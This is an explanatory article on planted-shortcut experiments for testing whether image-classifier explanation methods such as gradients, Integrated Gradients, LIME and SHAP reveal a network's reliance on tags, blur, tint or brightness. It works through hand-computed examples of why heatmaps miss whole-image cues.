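# Planted-shortcut tests: can explanation methods reveal a classifier's reliance on color, brightness, blur and other non-spatial cues?

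## What is a planted-shortcut test?

A planted-shortcut test is an experiment on explanation methods, which engineers use to find out why an image classifier gave a particular answer. Researchers add an irrelevant cue to some of the training images, check that the trained classifier depends on it, and then see whether the explanation method reveals that dependence. Because they chose the cue, they know what a correct explanation must show.

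*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test on hand X-rays, which radiologists routinely use to judge a child's bone age. The classifier had to sort the X-rays into five stages, from infancy to the years after puberty. The team took the 12,282 training images from a 2017 competition and pasted a hospital tag, the letters "MGH", onto those from the pre-puberty stage. The network they trained on these images usually classified the hand of an older or younger child as pre-puberty when they added the tag. For another network, they blurred the background of the pre-puberty images instead of adding the tag, and that network came to rely on the blur.

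Both networks have the same defect, and neither is fit for a clinic, but an explanation would have to show something different for each. The tag has a location, so a picture that highlights its three letters reveals the shortcut. Blur is a property of how pixels look. An engineer could learn where to look from a picture that highlights the background, but could hardly tell from it that sharpness is what matters there.

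### Shortcuts, and why test accuracy hides them

The tag and the blur are both shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task. Shortcuts also arise without being planted. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used the term to group previously separate cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In one case, networks that recognize cows on grass fail on cows at the beach. In another, a classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

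A simple network trained to tell stars from moons shows how a shortcut can escape notice. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned positions instead of shapes.

This is easy to miss because engineers usually shuffle their images and split them at random into a training set and a test set, so any accidental link between a cue and a label appears in both. In the star-and-moon data, at least three rules solve the task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). All of them score well on test images that resemble the training images, so you can't tell from accuracy on those images which rule a classifier uses. Engineers can build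 a test set that breaks a misleading pattern, but only if someone already suspects the pattern.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives several reasons why a network might learn the wrong rule when the right one is also available. Training rewards correct labels regardless of how the model arrives at them, and the irrelevant feature may be easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant one. The survey also distinguishes a misleading correlation in the data from a model's use of it. Pasting a tag onto X-rays creates the correlation, but finding out whether the network uses it takes an experiment. A model shows reliance on a cue if its predictions change when someone adds, removes or alters that cue.

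### The explanation methods under test

Explanation methods are meant to expose shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Most of the methods in these tests are attribution methods, which score each pixel or region by its contribution to the model's output. A heatmap is an image of these scores.

The simplest attribution method is the gradient. Write $f_k(x)$ for the model's score for class $k$ on image $x$, and $x_i$ for the value of pixel $i$. The pixel's attribution is

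$$\left|\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

which measures how strongly the class score reacts to a tiny change in that pixel. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image, typically 50, and averages their gradients.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the image with a baseline $x'$, usually an all-black picture. The method moves from the baseline to the image in a straight line and accumulates the gradients on the way:

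$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_k\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

These values add up to $f_k(x) - f_k(x')$ over all pixels. If the model gives the class a score of 0.9 for the photograph and 0 for the black baseline, the values sum to 0.9. A pixel that is the same in the image and the baseline gets a value of zero, because the factor in front of the integral is zero.

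Guided Backpropagation changes how a network computes its gradients by letting only positive signals pass backward through each active unit. Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from the outputs of the network's convolution filters, each of which detects a given pattern anywhere in the image. Its maps are therefore much coarser than the pixel-by-pixel ones.

LIME and SHAP instead measure how the prediction depends on which parts of the input are present. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighboring pixels. It grays out random selections of patches, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Each patch's score is its weight in that formula. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, treating features as players in a team and crediting each one with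 its average contribution to the prediction across the different teams it could join.

Some explanation methods don't produce heatmaps. Concept activation methods test how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as X-rays that carry the hospital tag. The usual version, TCAV, trains a linear classifier to separate those examples from other images using the activations in one of the network's layers. It then measures whether moving the activations in the concept's direction raises the class score. Training-example ranking orders the training images by how much the model's error on a given test image would change if each one counted for more in training. Researchers estimate this change with influence functions.

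### Why researchers plant the cue

Heatmaps' reputation as shortcut detectors comes largely from two demonstrations. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students, 12 named snow as a possible cue before seeing LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output score back to the pixels. They discovered a classifier that recognized horses by a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

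A find like the horse tag shows that a heatmap can expose a shortcut, but not how often heatmaps miss one. Measuring that requires cases where the correct explanation is known beforehand. Ordinary data cannot provide them because, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, the shortcuts one hopes to catch in a natural dataset are by definition unknown.

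When researchers don't know which features a model uses, they have to test heatmaps indirectly. One way is to check whether the heatmap agrees with human judgment, but a doctor and a network can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, so a heatmap that seems right to the doctor may be wrong about the network. Another is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and see whether the prediction changes. Zhou and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with a model that answers yes if either of two features is present. When both are present, deleting one doesn't change the answer, so that feature appears unimportant even though the model was using it. Planting a cue avoids these problems because the researchers know in advance what the explanation should identify.

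In a planted-shortcut test, researchers plant a cue in the images, train a model on them, confirm that the model relies on the cue, and then score the explanation. Zhou and colleagues, for example, collected photographs of pairs of easily confused bird species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, and altered those of one species in each pair. They then trained an ordinary image network from scratch on the photographs.

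The third step, checking that the model relies on the cue, is essential because a heatmap that doesn't highlight the cue is correct if the model doesn't use it. Adebayo and colleagues add the cue to clean images and measure how often the prediction switches to the linked class. They call this rate the "spurious score". Zhou and colleagues instead reassign the labels so that the original picture content no longer predicts them well. A model that passes such a check is called a spurious model. Many tests compare it with a normal model, which is similar but has been shown not to rely on the cue.

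Attribution methods are scored against the effective region, which is the set of pixels that the planted cue changes. A good heatmap of a spurious model should put its weight there. If the normal model's heatmap also highlights the tag, that is a false alarm, and an engineer who trusted it would reject a sound model. Methods that explain a model through concepts or training examples don't mark pixels, so Adebayo and colleagues compare the rankings that the two models produce.

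### Marks, tints and blurs

Planted cues can be localized or non-spatial, and the difference matters a lot for heatmaps. A localized cue is a distinct mark in one place, such as a text tag, a colored square or a stripe. A non-spatial cue changes the color, brightness, sharpness or noise of pixels without adding an object. It may affect only part of the image, and if it affects all of it, it is called a whole-image cue.

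In the two best-known studies, "blur" and "hue shift" refer to changes to only part of the picture, though readers can easily take them to mean changes to the whole. Adebayo and colleagues blurred only the background. Zhou and colleagues blurred the picture outside a central circle, dimmed it inside one, and shifted the hue only within a vertical stripe, where the colors changed in a wave from top to bottom. They also confined pixel noise to a stripe.

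Other researchers altered every pixel of an image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) added noise to whole images of simple synthetic shapes. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures, then had a network separate animals from vehicles. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tinted pictures of clothing with a color linked to the type of garment.

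| Study | Localized cues | Non-spatial cues on part of the image | Whole-image cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Hospital tag; vertical stripes | Background blur | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | Watermark text | Blur at the edges; dimmed center; hue shift in a stripe; noise in a stripe | None |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Small square; vertical stripe | None | Noise |
| Clark and colleagues | Translucent watermark | None | Lightness shift |
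| Dembinsky and colleagues | Colored square | None | Color cast |

Dembinsky and colleagues also linked the type of garment to the kind of scene behind it. This cue fits none of the columns because it replaces the background rather than adding a single mark.

Zhou and colleagues had a practical reason to limit their cues to part of the image. They score a heatmap by the share of its total weight that falls inside the effective region. If that region is the whole image, every heatmap scores 100 percent, even a random one, so the score is useless. Ribeiro and colleagues noted the difficulty with whole-image cues before these tests existed. In the paper that introduced LIME, they wrote that if a model labels sepia-toned images "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels can explain why.

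## How can one be sure the model relies on the planted cue?

Planting a cue in the training data doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a dataset that combines X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer center. Most of the cancer cases come from the center, which prints a small timestamp on its images. A network trained on this dataset might rely on the timestamp, on the tumors themselves, or on both, and it could score well in each case.

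### Two benchmarks with pasted backgrounds

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects cut from photographs into pictures of scenes. They used ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, and made 1,000 pictures of each combination. They trained one network on these pictures to name the object and another to name the scene. To test what each network relied on, they then removed the object or the scene. The object network's accuracy was 91% on complete pictures and 93% when gray replaced the scene, but it fell to 10%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes, when they removed the object. The scene network showed the reverse pattern.

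In a second experiment they trained ten scene networks and pasted a dog into every bamboo-forest picture. For the first network, no other scene had a dog, and each later network had dogs in one more scene, until all ten scenes had them. The first network recognized 97% of bamboo forests with the dog and 78% without it, so it used the dog but could still recognize most forests from the scenery. Once seven or more of the ten scenes had dogs, removing the dog changed the accuracy by at most two points.

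Because of such mixed cases, Yang and Kim claim to know only relative importance, meaning that a heatmap should give the dog more weight for a network that depends on it more. TCAV and Grad-CAM followed the loss of accuracy most closely. Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed from one network to the next and always showed the dog's edges. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient produced the fewest false alarms, cases where a pasted object got more weight than the more useful scenery it covered.

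Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, went further and specified the correct heatmap. They placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. It scored 97% both on pictures with the animals and on the skies and forests alone. They concluded that the network had learned the backgrounds, so the ideal heatmap would have all its weight on the background.

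Adebayo and colleagues compared this ideal with the heatmaps of fifteen attribution methods, using structural similarity, a measure that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. All fifteen scored higher, between 0.78 and 0.98, against a second target, which weighted the background by the heatmap of a background without an animal. They concluded that attribution methods can diagnose a background shortcut. The second comparison is weak support for this, since a method that always highlights the same leaves and clouds would score well whatever the network relied on.

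The bigger problem is that the benchmark's ideal heatmap may be wrong. An accuracy of 97% on backgrounds alone proves that the background is enough for the network, but not that the network ignores the animal. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it did well on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. For such a network, either the animal or the background may be enough to produce each answer. A heatmap that highlights the animal could then be accurate, but the 2020 benchmark would count it as wrong.

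A network that recognizes animals even when the background is removed must have learned something useful about them. Such images are unlike anything it saw in training, which could explain a low score but is a much weaker reason to distrust a high one. The result discredits the assumed answer, but it doesn't show how much the animal counts when the background is there too.

Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that a scene network in the 2019 benchmark could rely on the scenery alone, however closely the dog matched the label. Yang and Kim's figures are partial evidence against this, since the accuracy of a network that relied on scenery alone would not have dropped from 97% to 78%. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Yang and Kim tested this, but still object that the test images were unlike the training images, which makes a fall in accuracy hard to interpret.

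They also point out that cutting and pasting lets information leak from one part of the picture to the other. The pixels around a dog-shaped hole in a bamboo forest belong to the background, yet they show the outline of a dog. A network could use that outline, and a heatmap highlighting the background would not show whether the network used the outline or the bamboo.

### Label reassignment

The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose is to make the original content of the images a poor guide to the labels, so that only the planted cue can explain a high score. For a task with two classes, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", the procedure is as follows:

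1. Start with a set of images and their true labels.
2. Keep each label with probability $r$, and otherwise flip it to the other class.
3. Apply the cue according to the new label. For example, put a watermark on every image whose new label is "cancer" and leave the rest alone.
4. Train a network on the altered images with the new labels, and measure its accuracy on test images that have gone through the same treatment.

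A network that disregards the watermark can at best recognize the true class of every image. The new label agrees with the true class in a share $r$ of cases, so this perfect diagnostician would have an expected accuracy of $r$. If $r$ is below one half, it would do better to give the opposite answer every time, which yields $1-r$. The expected accuracy without the cue is therefore at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r).$$

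A network that uses the watermark can classify every image correctly, and one whose expected accuracy is above $p^*$ must be using it. The procedure also works for more than two classes. In that case, researchers choose a probability for each change from an old label to a new one, and the largest of these probabilities is the bound on accuracy without the watermark.

In most of the bird experiments, $r$ was 0.5, so a coin toss decided each label and the photographs with the cue were an even mixture of both species. The team trained 100 networks this way, each on a random pair of similar species with a random type of cue. They analyzed heatmaps only for the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy.

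A network could still exceed the bound by luck, because the reassigned labels in a finite test set might happen to suit it. For a test set of $N$ images, the probability that a network without access to the cue reaches an accuracy of $p$ or higher is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN\rfloor}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

Each test set had 200 photographs, 100 from each species. To reach 95%, a network has to get at least 190 right. With $r=0.5$, this is as likely as getting at least 190 heads in 200 tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of about $1.5\times10^{-44}$. Even among 100 trained networks, the chance that any would reach 95% by luck is negligible.

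The guarantee weakens as $r$ rises and the original content becomes informative again. With $r=0.9$, a network that recognizes the birds perfectly and ignores the cue has about a 0.8% chance of getting the 190 correct answers needed to pass. The table gives the figures for several values of $r$.

| Probability of keeping a label ($r$) | Highest expected accuracy without the cue | Chance of 190 or more correct out of 200 without the cue | Smallest share of the credit due to the cue |
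|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | $1.5\times10^{-44}$ | 100% |
| 0.7 | 70% | $6\times10^{-19}$ | 80% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.8% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 100% | No useful limit | 50% |

The last column matters because passing the accuracy check proves that the cue contributes something, but not how much. At $r=0.5$ a nearly perfect network has nothing else to go on. For higher values, Zhou and colleagues turn to the Shapley value, treating the altered pixels and the remaining pixels as two players. For a perfect network, accuracy is 0.5 with neither player, 1 with the altered pixels alone, some value $a$ with the remaining pixels alone, and 1 with both. The Shapley value averages the gain from the altered pixels when they come first and when they come second:

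$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0.5)+(1-a)\big].$$

The total gain to divide is 0.5, so the altered pixels account for a fraction $1.5-a$ of it. Since $a$ cannot exceed $r$, that fraction is at least $1.5-r$.

The bottom row of the table shows a weakness of this calculation. At $r=1$ no labels have been changed, so a network could ignore the cue and still be perfect, but the formula attributes half of the result to the cue. This happens because Zhou and colleagues define accuracy "with the altered pixels alone" as the accuracy the network would have if it confused all images that agree on those pixels. The cue matches the label perfectly, so the confused images all have the same label and confusing them does not lower accuracy. The team calls this consequence counterintuitive and leaves open whether it is reasonable. The figures for high $r$ are better read as a consistency check on heatmaps than as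 proof of what the network used.

### When the missing cue is the evidence

Knowing that a network uses a watermark isn't enough to determine which pixels a heatmap should highlight. If every image of one class has a watermark along the top edge and every image of the other class has one along the bottom, a network could use only the top edge and predict the second class whenever there is no watermark there. For an image of the second class, the correct heatmap would highlight an empty strip at the top. Researchers who expected the bottom watermark to be highlighted would wrongly reject this heatmap.

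Zhou and colleagues therefore score heatmaps against the joint effective region, the union of the effective regions of all the cues in the dataset, which in this example includes both edges. If only one class has a watermark, the region is wherever a watermark is or could have been, in images of both classes. Their own watermark appeared at a random position inside a fixed rectangle, so they counted the whole rectangle. They argue that the two earlier benchmarks often overlook this and consider only the cue of the class in question.

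The joint region also prevents the leak that cutting and pasting creates. A cutout leaves its outline in the surrounding pixels, but the joint region contains every pixel that any cue can change, so with $r=0.5$ the pixels outside it carry no information about the label.

The drawback is that a larger region makes the test easier for heatmaps to pass. If the watermark can appear anywhere in a rectangle that fills 40% of the picture, a heatmap with random weights would place about 40% of its weight there.

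### Adding the cue to clean images

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues leave the labels unchanged and test each network after training. They create the training data with a "spurious contamination function", which adds a cue to an image only if the image's label is the one class linked to that cue, such as pre-puberty for the hospital tag. In a second medical task, which grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, the cue appears only in grade 2 images.

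The spurious score is the rate at which predictions switch to the linked class when the team adds the cue. If $x$ is a clean image, $x_c$ is the same image with cue $c$, and $j$ is the linked class, the score is

$$P\big(\text{prediction for } x_c = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction for } x \neq j\big).$$

The condition excludes images that the network classifies as pre-puberty without the tag, since these cannot switch to that class. For example, if a network places 100 untagged hand X-rays in the other four stages, and 90 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, the score is 0.9.

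Adebayo and colleagues call a network a spurious model if it scores above 0.85 for one of the cues, and a normal model if it scores below 0.1 for the tag, the stripes and the blur in every class. Networks in between belong to neither group, and this wide gap should make any difference between the two groups' explanations easy to see.

The normal model is especially useful as a control for blur. Unlike a tag, blur removes detail from the picture, so a network's answer might change simply because the detail it needs is gone. If that were the reason, blurring should change the normal model's answers too. A score above 0.85 for the model trained with the blur cue and below 0.1 for the normal model suggests that the former has learned to treat blur as a sign of pre-puberty.

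The 2022 paper also comes closest to replying to the criticism of the 2020 benchmark. Adebayo and colleagues write that their findings align with those of Zhou and colleagues, whom they credit with a method for controlling what a model depends on. In their dog-breed task, they replace the 2020 background cue with the tag, stripes and blur. But they do not address the claim that a network trained on the 2020 data could also recognize the animals without the background, and they still cite the older result as evidence that attribution methods can detect a known shortcut. The older design also stayed in use. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a model "with known spurious correlations" built on the work of Adebayo and colleagues, and uses it to judge which attribution methods would help people find such a problem.

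### What the two checks guarantee

Both checks work for cues without a location, unlike heatmap scoring, which requires a region. The accuracy bound depends only on the labels and the spurious score only on predictions, so either could show that a network relies on a color cast across the whole picture.

Methods differ in how strongly they prove that a model relies on the planted cue. Label reassignment with $r=0.5$ comes close to proving that the network uses nothing but the cue. Zhou and colleagues note that if a network reaches 95% accuracy, other features can have misled it on at most the 5% of answers it gets wrong. One can therefore expect nearly all of a heatmap's weight to fall inside the joint effective region.

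A high spurious score shows that the cue usually determines the prediction when it conflicts with the rest of the image. The 2020 benchmark, which used empty backgrounds, did not establish this. A comparable test would have put dogs in the sky and birds in the bamboo forest. If adding a tag to an X-ray of an older hand switches the prediction to "pre-puberty", the tag must be responsible. But when the tagged X-ray shows the hand of a child who really is in the pre-puberty stage, the network may use both the tag and the bones, and the score cannot separate their effects. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless define the ideal explanation as one that assigns relevance only to the cue. For these images, a heatmap that also highlights some bone might be more accurate.

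Zhou and colleagues' objection to Yang and Kim also applies to the spurious score. In training, the tag appeared only on pre-puberty hands, so an older hand with a tag is a new kind of image. The objection is weaker here because unfamiliar images should cause many kinds of errors, while the score counts only switches to one class.

Label reassignment gives a stronger guarantee but makes the test less realistic. With $r=0.5$ the labels are random, so the network has nothing to learn except the cue, whereas real datasets also contain genuine evidence for the label. An explanation method that finds a cue when it is the only signal might miss it when it is one of several. Zhou and colleagues can make other evidence useful again by raising $r$, but they then lose certainty about how much the cue matters.

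The hand X-rays are closer to practice, because the labels are true and the network still has to use the bones to tell the other four stages apart. But the cue appears in every pre-puberty image and in no others. By contrast, the source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered appeared in only about a fifth of the horse pictures, so their classifier must have recognized the rest some other way.

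## Why might a heatmap miss a cue spread over the whole image?

Label reassignment or a high spurious score can show that a network relies on a color cast. A heatmap has to represent that reliance as one number per pixel, which can lose much of the information. Three toy detectors, worked by hand, illustrate how. They are simpler than real networks. Each responds to a single property of the whole image and ignores everything else, so we know what a correct explanation would be.

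### A brightness detector

Take a gray image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It has $N = 50{,}176$ pixels. The detector's score is their mean:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i.$$

The gradient is $1/N$ at every pixel, so the heatmap is uniform. This is correct, since every pixel counts equally, but it gives an engineer no pattern to investigate. Software that stretches each map to fill its color scale makes the problem worse by turning tiny differences in a nearly uniform map into visible patterns.

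Occlusion, a method that hides one patch at a time and records how far the score falls, does little better. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers about 0.5% of the image. If the mean brightness is 0.60, painting an all-white patch black lowers it to 0.595, the largest drop that blacking out one patch can cause.

With a decision threshold added, the detector answers "vehicle" whenever the mean exceeds 0.55, and hiding any single patch leaves the answer unchanged. Flipping it would require blacking out 17 patches of average brightness, about 9% of the picture. A method that hides one patch at a time and tracks only the answer therefore gives every patch a score of zero. The gradient of a hard threshold is also zero here. Zhou and colleagues described this problem for a model that needs only one of two features. Here, the detector can do without any one of 196 patches.

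Integrated Gradients from a black baseline gives pixel $i$ the value $x_i/N$, which makes the heatmap a copy of the photograph. A white dog on a dark lawn appears bright in the heatmap, although the detector can't recognize dogs. The values add up to the score of 0.60, as they should. With a white baseline they become $(x_i - 1)/N$, and the dark lawn gets the most negative values.

The choice of baseline also matters in a much larger model with known workings. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the weights of a 17-layer network by hand so that it counted the pixels of each color and output the most common color. They therefore knew exactly which pixels mattered. Integrated Gradients failed their accuracy test with the usual black baseline but passed with the images' true background, a gray only slightly lighter than black.

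They could supply the true baseline because they had designed the pictures. If someone has lightened a photograph by 0.1 throughout, the matching baseline is the original photograph. Integrated Gradients then correctly gives every pixel the same value, $0.1/N$. But only someone who already knows about the lightening can construct that baseline.

### A tint detector

A color image has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel. Suppose the tint detector's score is the mean red value minus the mean blue value, so an orange cast raises it. For an image with $N$ pixels, the gradient is $+1/N$ for every red value, zero for every green value and $-1/N$ for every blue value. These numbers completely describe the cue, which is more red and less blue at every pixel.

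A heatmap shows only one number per pixel, so the software has to merge the values from the three color channels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), the source of the standard gradient heatmap, takes the largest absolute value across the color channels. *There and Back Again* (2020) discusses both this rule and a plain sum for merging channels inside a network. Clark and colleagues averaged the absolute values in their watermark experiment, which gives the same picture as adding the absolute values.

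The table shows each pixel's merged gradient for the tint detector, its opposite, and a detector that measures brightness by averaging all three channels.

| Merging rule | Brightness | Red minus blue | Blue minus red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | $1/(3N)$ | $1/N$ | $1/N$ |
| Sum of absolute values | $1/N$ | $2/N$ | $2/N$ |
| Signed sum | $1/N$ | 0 | 0 |

After scaling for display, all the nonzero entries produce the same uniform heatmap, so an orange cast, a blue cast and extra brightness look identical. With the signed sum, both tint detectors appear to use nothing in the image.

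Integrated Gradients keeps some of the color, but ties it to individual objects rather than the whole image. From a black baseline, the signed sum at a pixel is its red value minus its blue value, divided by $N$, so the heatmap highlights whatever is reddest in the scene, perhaps a jacket. Adding absolute values instead gives a heatmap close to the image's brightness.

One remedy is to make a separate map for each color, as Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020) did in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*. They started from RISE, which blacks out random parts of an image many times and averages the model's confidence over the versions that leave a given pixel visible. Their variant paints the random parts in several fixed colors. For each color and pixel, it compares the model's average confidence when the pixel is painted that color with its average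 when the pixel is unchanged. On a stop sign, the map for red highlighted the area around the lettering, while the other colors mattered less.

For the tint detector, this formula would give a red map that is positive almost everywhere and a blue map that is negative almost everywhere, revealing the cast. This is an extrapolation, since Hatakeyama and colleagues tested the method on traffic signs and ordinary photographs.

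### A blur detector

The blur detector penalizes differences between neighboring pixels, so a smoother image gets a higher score:

$$f(x) = -\sum_{\text{neighbors } i,j} (x_i - x_j)^2.$$

Along a single row of pixels, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 2\,(x_{i-1} - 2x_i + x_{i+1}).$$

The expression in parentheses is a second difference, which measures how much the slope of the brightness changes at a pixel. Suppose a row jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 in a single step. The gradient is 1.2 in size at the pixels on either side of the jump and zero elsewhere. If blur spreads the jump over five equal steps, the gradient is only 0.24 in size at the two ends of the ramp and zero between them.

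For an X-ray with a sharp hand on a blurred background, like those in Adebayo and colleagues' bone-age test, the heatmap would therefore trace the bones. An engineer would probably conclude that the detector relies on the hand, even though the smooth background keeps its score up. The gradient correctly shows where a small change would affect the score most, but the cue is not in that part of the image.

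In two dimensions, this gradient is, up to a constant, the output of the Laplace filter, a standard edge detector. Clark and colleagues use that filter as a control because its output doesn't depend on the model. For the blur detector, a heatmap that looks like the control is still an accurate gradient, so this resemblance alone doesn't prove that a heatmap is independent of the model.

A black baseline is also a problem because it already contains the cue. It is supposed to represent an image with nothing in it, but an all-black image is perfectly smooth and gets the highest possible blur score. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's brightness by its second difference, so the blurred area again gets almost no attribution.

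Occlusion might mark the right area only because covering it adds new edges. For example, covering a 16 by 16 patch of blurred background with plain gray creates a sharp border of 64 pairs of neighboring pixels. If the gray differs from its surroundings by 0.2, the border lowers the score by 2.56, so the background would look important.

### Methods that work with regions

LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes, and engineers often run SHAP on superpixels too. Superpixels follow colors and edges, which suits objects. A color cast has no outline, so no single superpixel contains it. Hiding one superpixel removes the cast only from that area, along with everything else there.

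For the brightness detector, LIME and SHAP both give a segment a score exactly equal to its share of the image's area multiplied by the difference between its mean brightness and the filling's. With a mid-gray filling of 0.5, a segment that covers 2% of the image and has a brightness of 0.9 scores $0.02 \times 0.4 = 0.008$. Large, bright segments get the highest scores, and segments darker than the filling get negative ones. If the filling is each segment's own average color, every score is zero, because replacing a segment leaves the image's mean brightness unchanged.

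The credit is even harder to interpret when the detector has a threshold. For example, a detector might label an image "retro" as long as at least 20 of its 50 equal-sized segments keep their sepia tone. SHAP would divide the credit equally, giving 2% to each segment. This division is fair, but it doesn't show that the detector relies on sepia.

Better segmentation doesn't solve this, because a cue spread over the whole image has no borders for a segmentation program to find. On the hand-built network of Zhang and colleagues, LIME passed the accuracy test with one segmentation program and failed with another, but the relevant pixels there formed colored patches with clear borders, which a good program could find.

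Newer methods still start from regions of the image. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, argue that the choice of unit determines what an explanation can express. They replace superpixels with shapes found in the image and label each one by size and geometry, such as a small circle or a large elongated structure. The labels add a description to the location, but they do not cover color or sharpness. The method also excludes the shape that covers the full image, and any pixels outside the remaining shapes stay unchanged throughout the calculation, including any tint.

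An auditing method in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model Bias* (2026) divides each heatmap into a grid, averages the scores in each cell and ranks the cells. It then looks for patterns that recur across images. This suits shortcuts that occupy a particular part of the image. But if a heatmap has nearly the same score everywhere, the method still ranks some cells above others, even when the differences are tiny.

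### When the correct region is the whole image

Even if a heatmap did respond to a whole-image cue, the usual scores could not show it. Zhou and colleagues measure the share of a heatmap's weight that falls inside the effective region, which is 100% for every heatmap when that region is the whole image. The score becomes gradually less useful as the region grows. A random heatmap scores about the same as the region's share of the image, so a perfect heatmap can beat it by 60 percentage points if the region covers 40% of the image, but by only 10 points if it covers 90%.

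Other localization scores are also uninformative when the correct region is the whole image. A heatmap passes the pointing game if its highest point lies inside the correct region, so every heatmap passes. Precision, the share of highlighted pixels that are correct, is always 100%. Recall, the share of correct pixels that are highlighted, depends only on how many pixels the method highlights. A program that highlighted every pixel without using the model would score perfectly on all three.

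Scoring a heatmap against the object instead of the cue doesn't help much. Dembinsky and colleagues measure how much of a heatmap's weight falls on the garment. If the shortcut is a colored square in the corner, weight on the garment is at least not on the shortcut, but a color cast covers the garment too. Suppose the garment fills 30% of the picture and a network uses only the tint. A flat heatmap would score 30%, and one that happened to follow a bright garment would score higher, even though the network doesn't use the garment's shape.

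Researchers can score importance by something other than location. For their lightness cue, Clark and colleagues converted images to hue, lightness and saturation, and measured the share of importance assigned to the lightness channel. This avoids having to define a region for the cue, but the scores still depend on the baseline. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline multiplies each gradient by the channel's value, so a brighter image tends to give lightness a larger share whatever the network has learned. The measured shares did rise with brightness.

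Another option is to delete the highlighted pixels and see how far the score falls. If deleted pixels are replaced with black, the Integrated Gradients heatmap for the brightness detector, which is a copy of the photograph, would do perfectly on this test, because blacking out the brightest pixels first lowers the mean as fast as possible. But the heatmap would still look like a white dog, so the engineer could still miss that the detector responds to average brightness.

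### Where and what

A heatmap can miss such a cue in two ways. It can be wrong, as when a signed sum gives zero to every pixel that the tint detector uses. It can also be correct but show only where the evidence lies, not what it is. The brightness detector's flat gradient is an example, since a tint detector could produce the same map. A more accurate attribution method can fix only the first problem.

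The second failure also occurs with localized cues, though it often does no harm there, because a viewer who sees three highlighted letters can read them. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows a heatmap for a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, that highlights the bird's black eye and a red stripe on its head. The heatmap doesn't show whether the network used their color, shape or both. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) treats this as an inherent limit of attribution methods, which leave people to guess what kind of feature the model has found.

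When a heatmap misses such a cue, people may be worse at guessing it than they would be without a heatmap. In the user study from *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heatmaps were more likely than those who didn't to name parts such as legs and tails as important, and they mentioned color and background less often.

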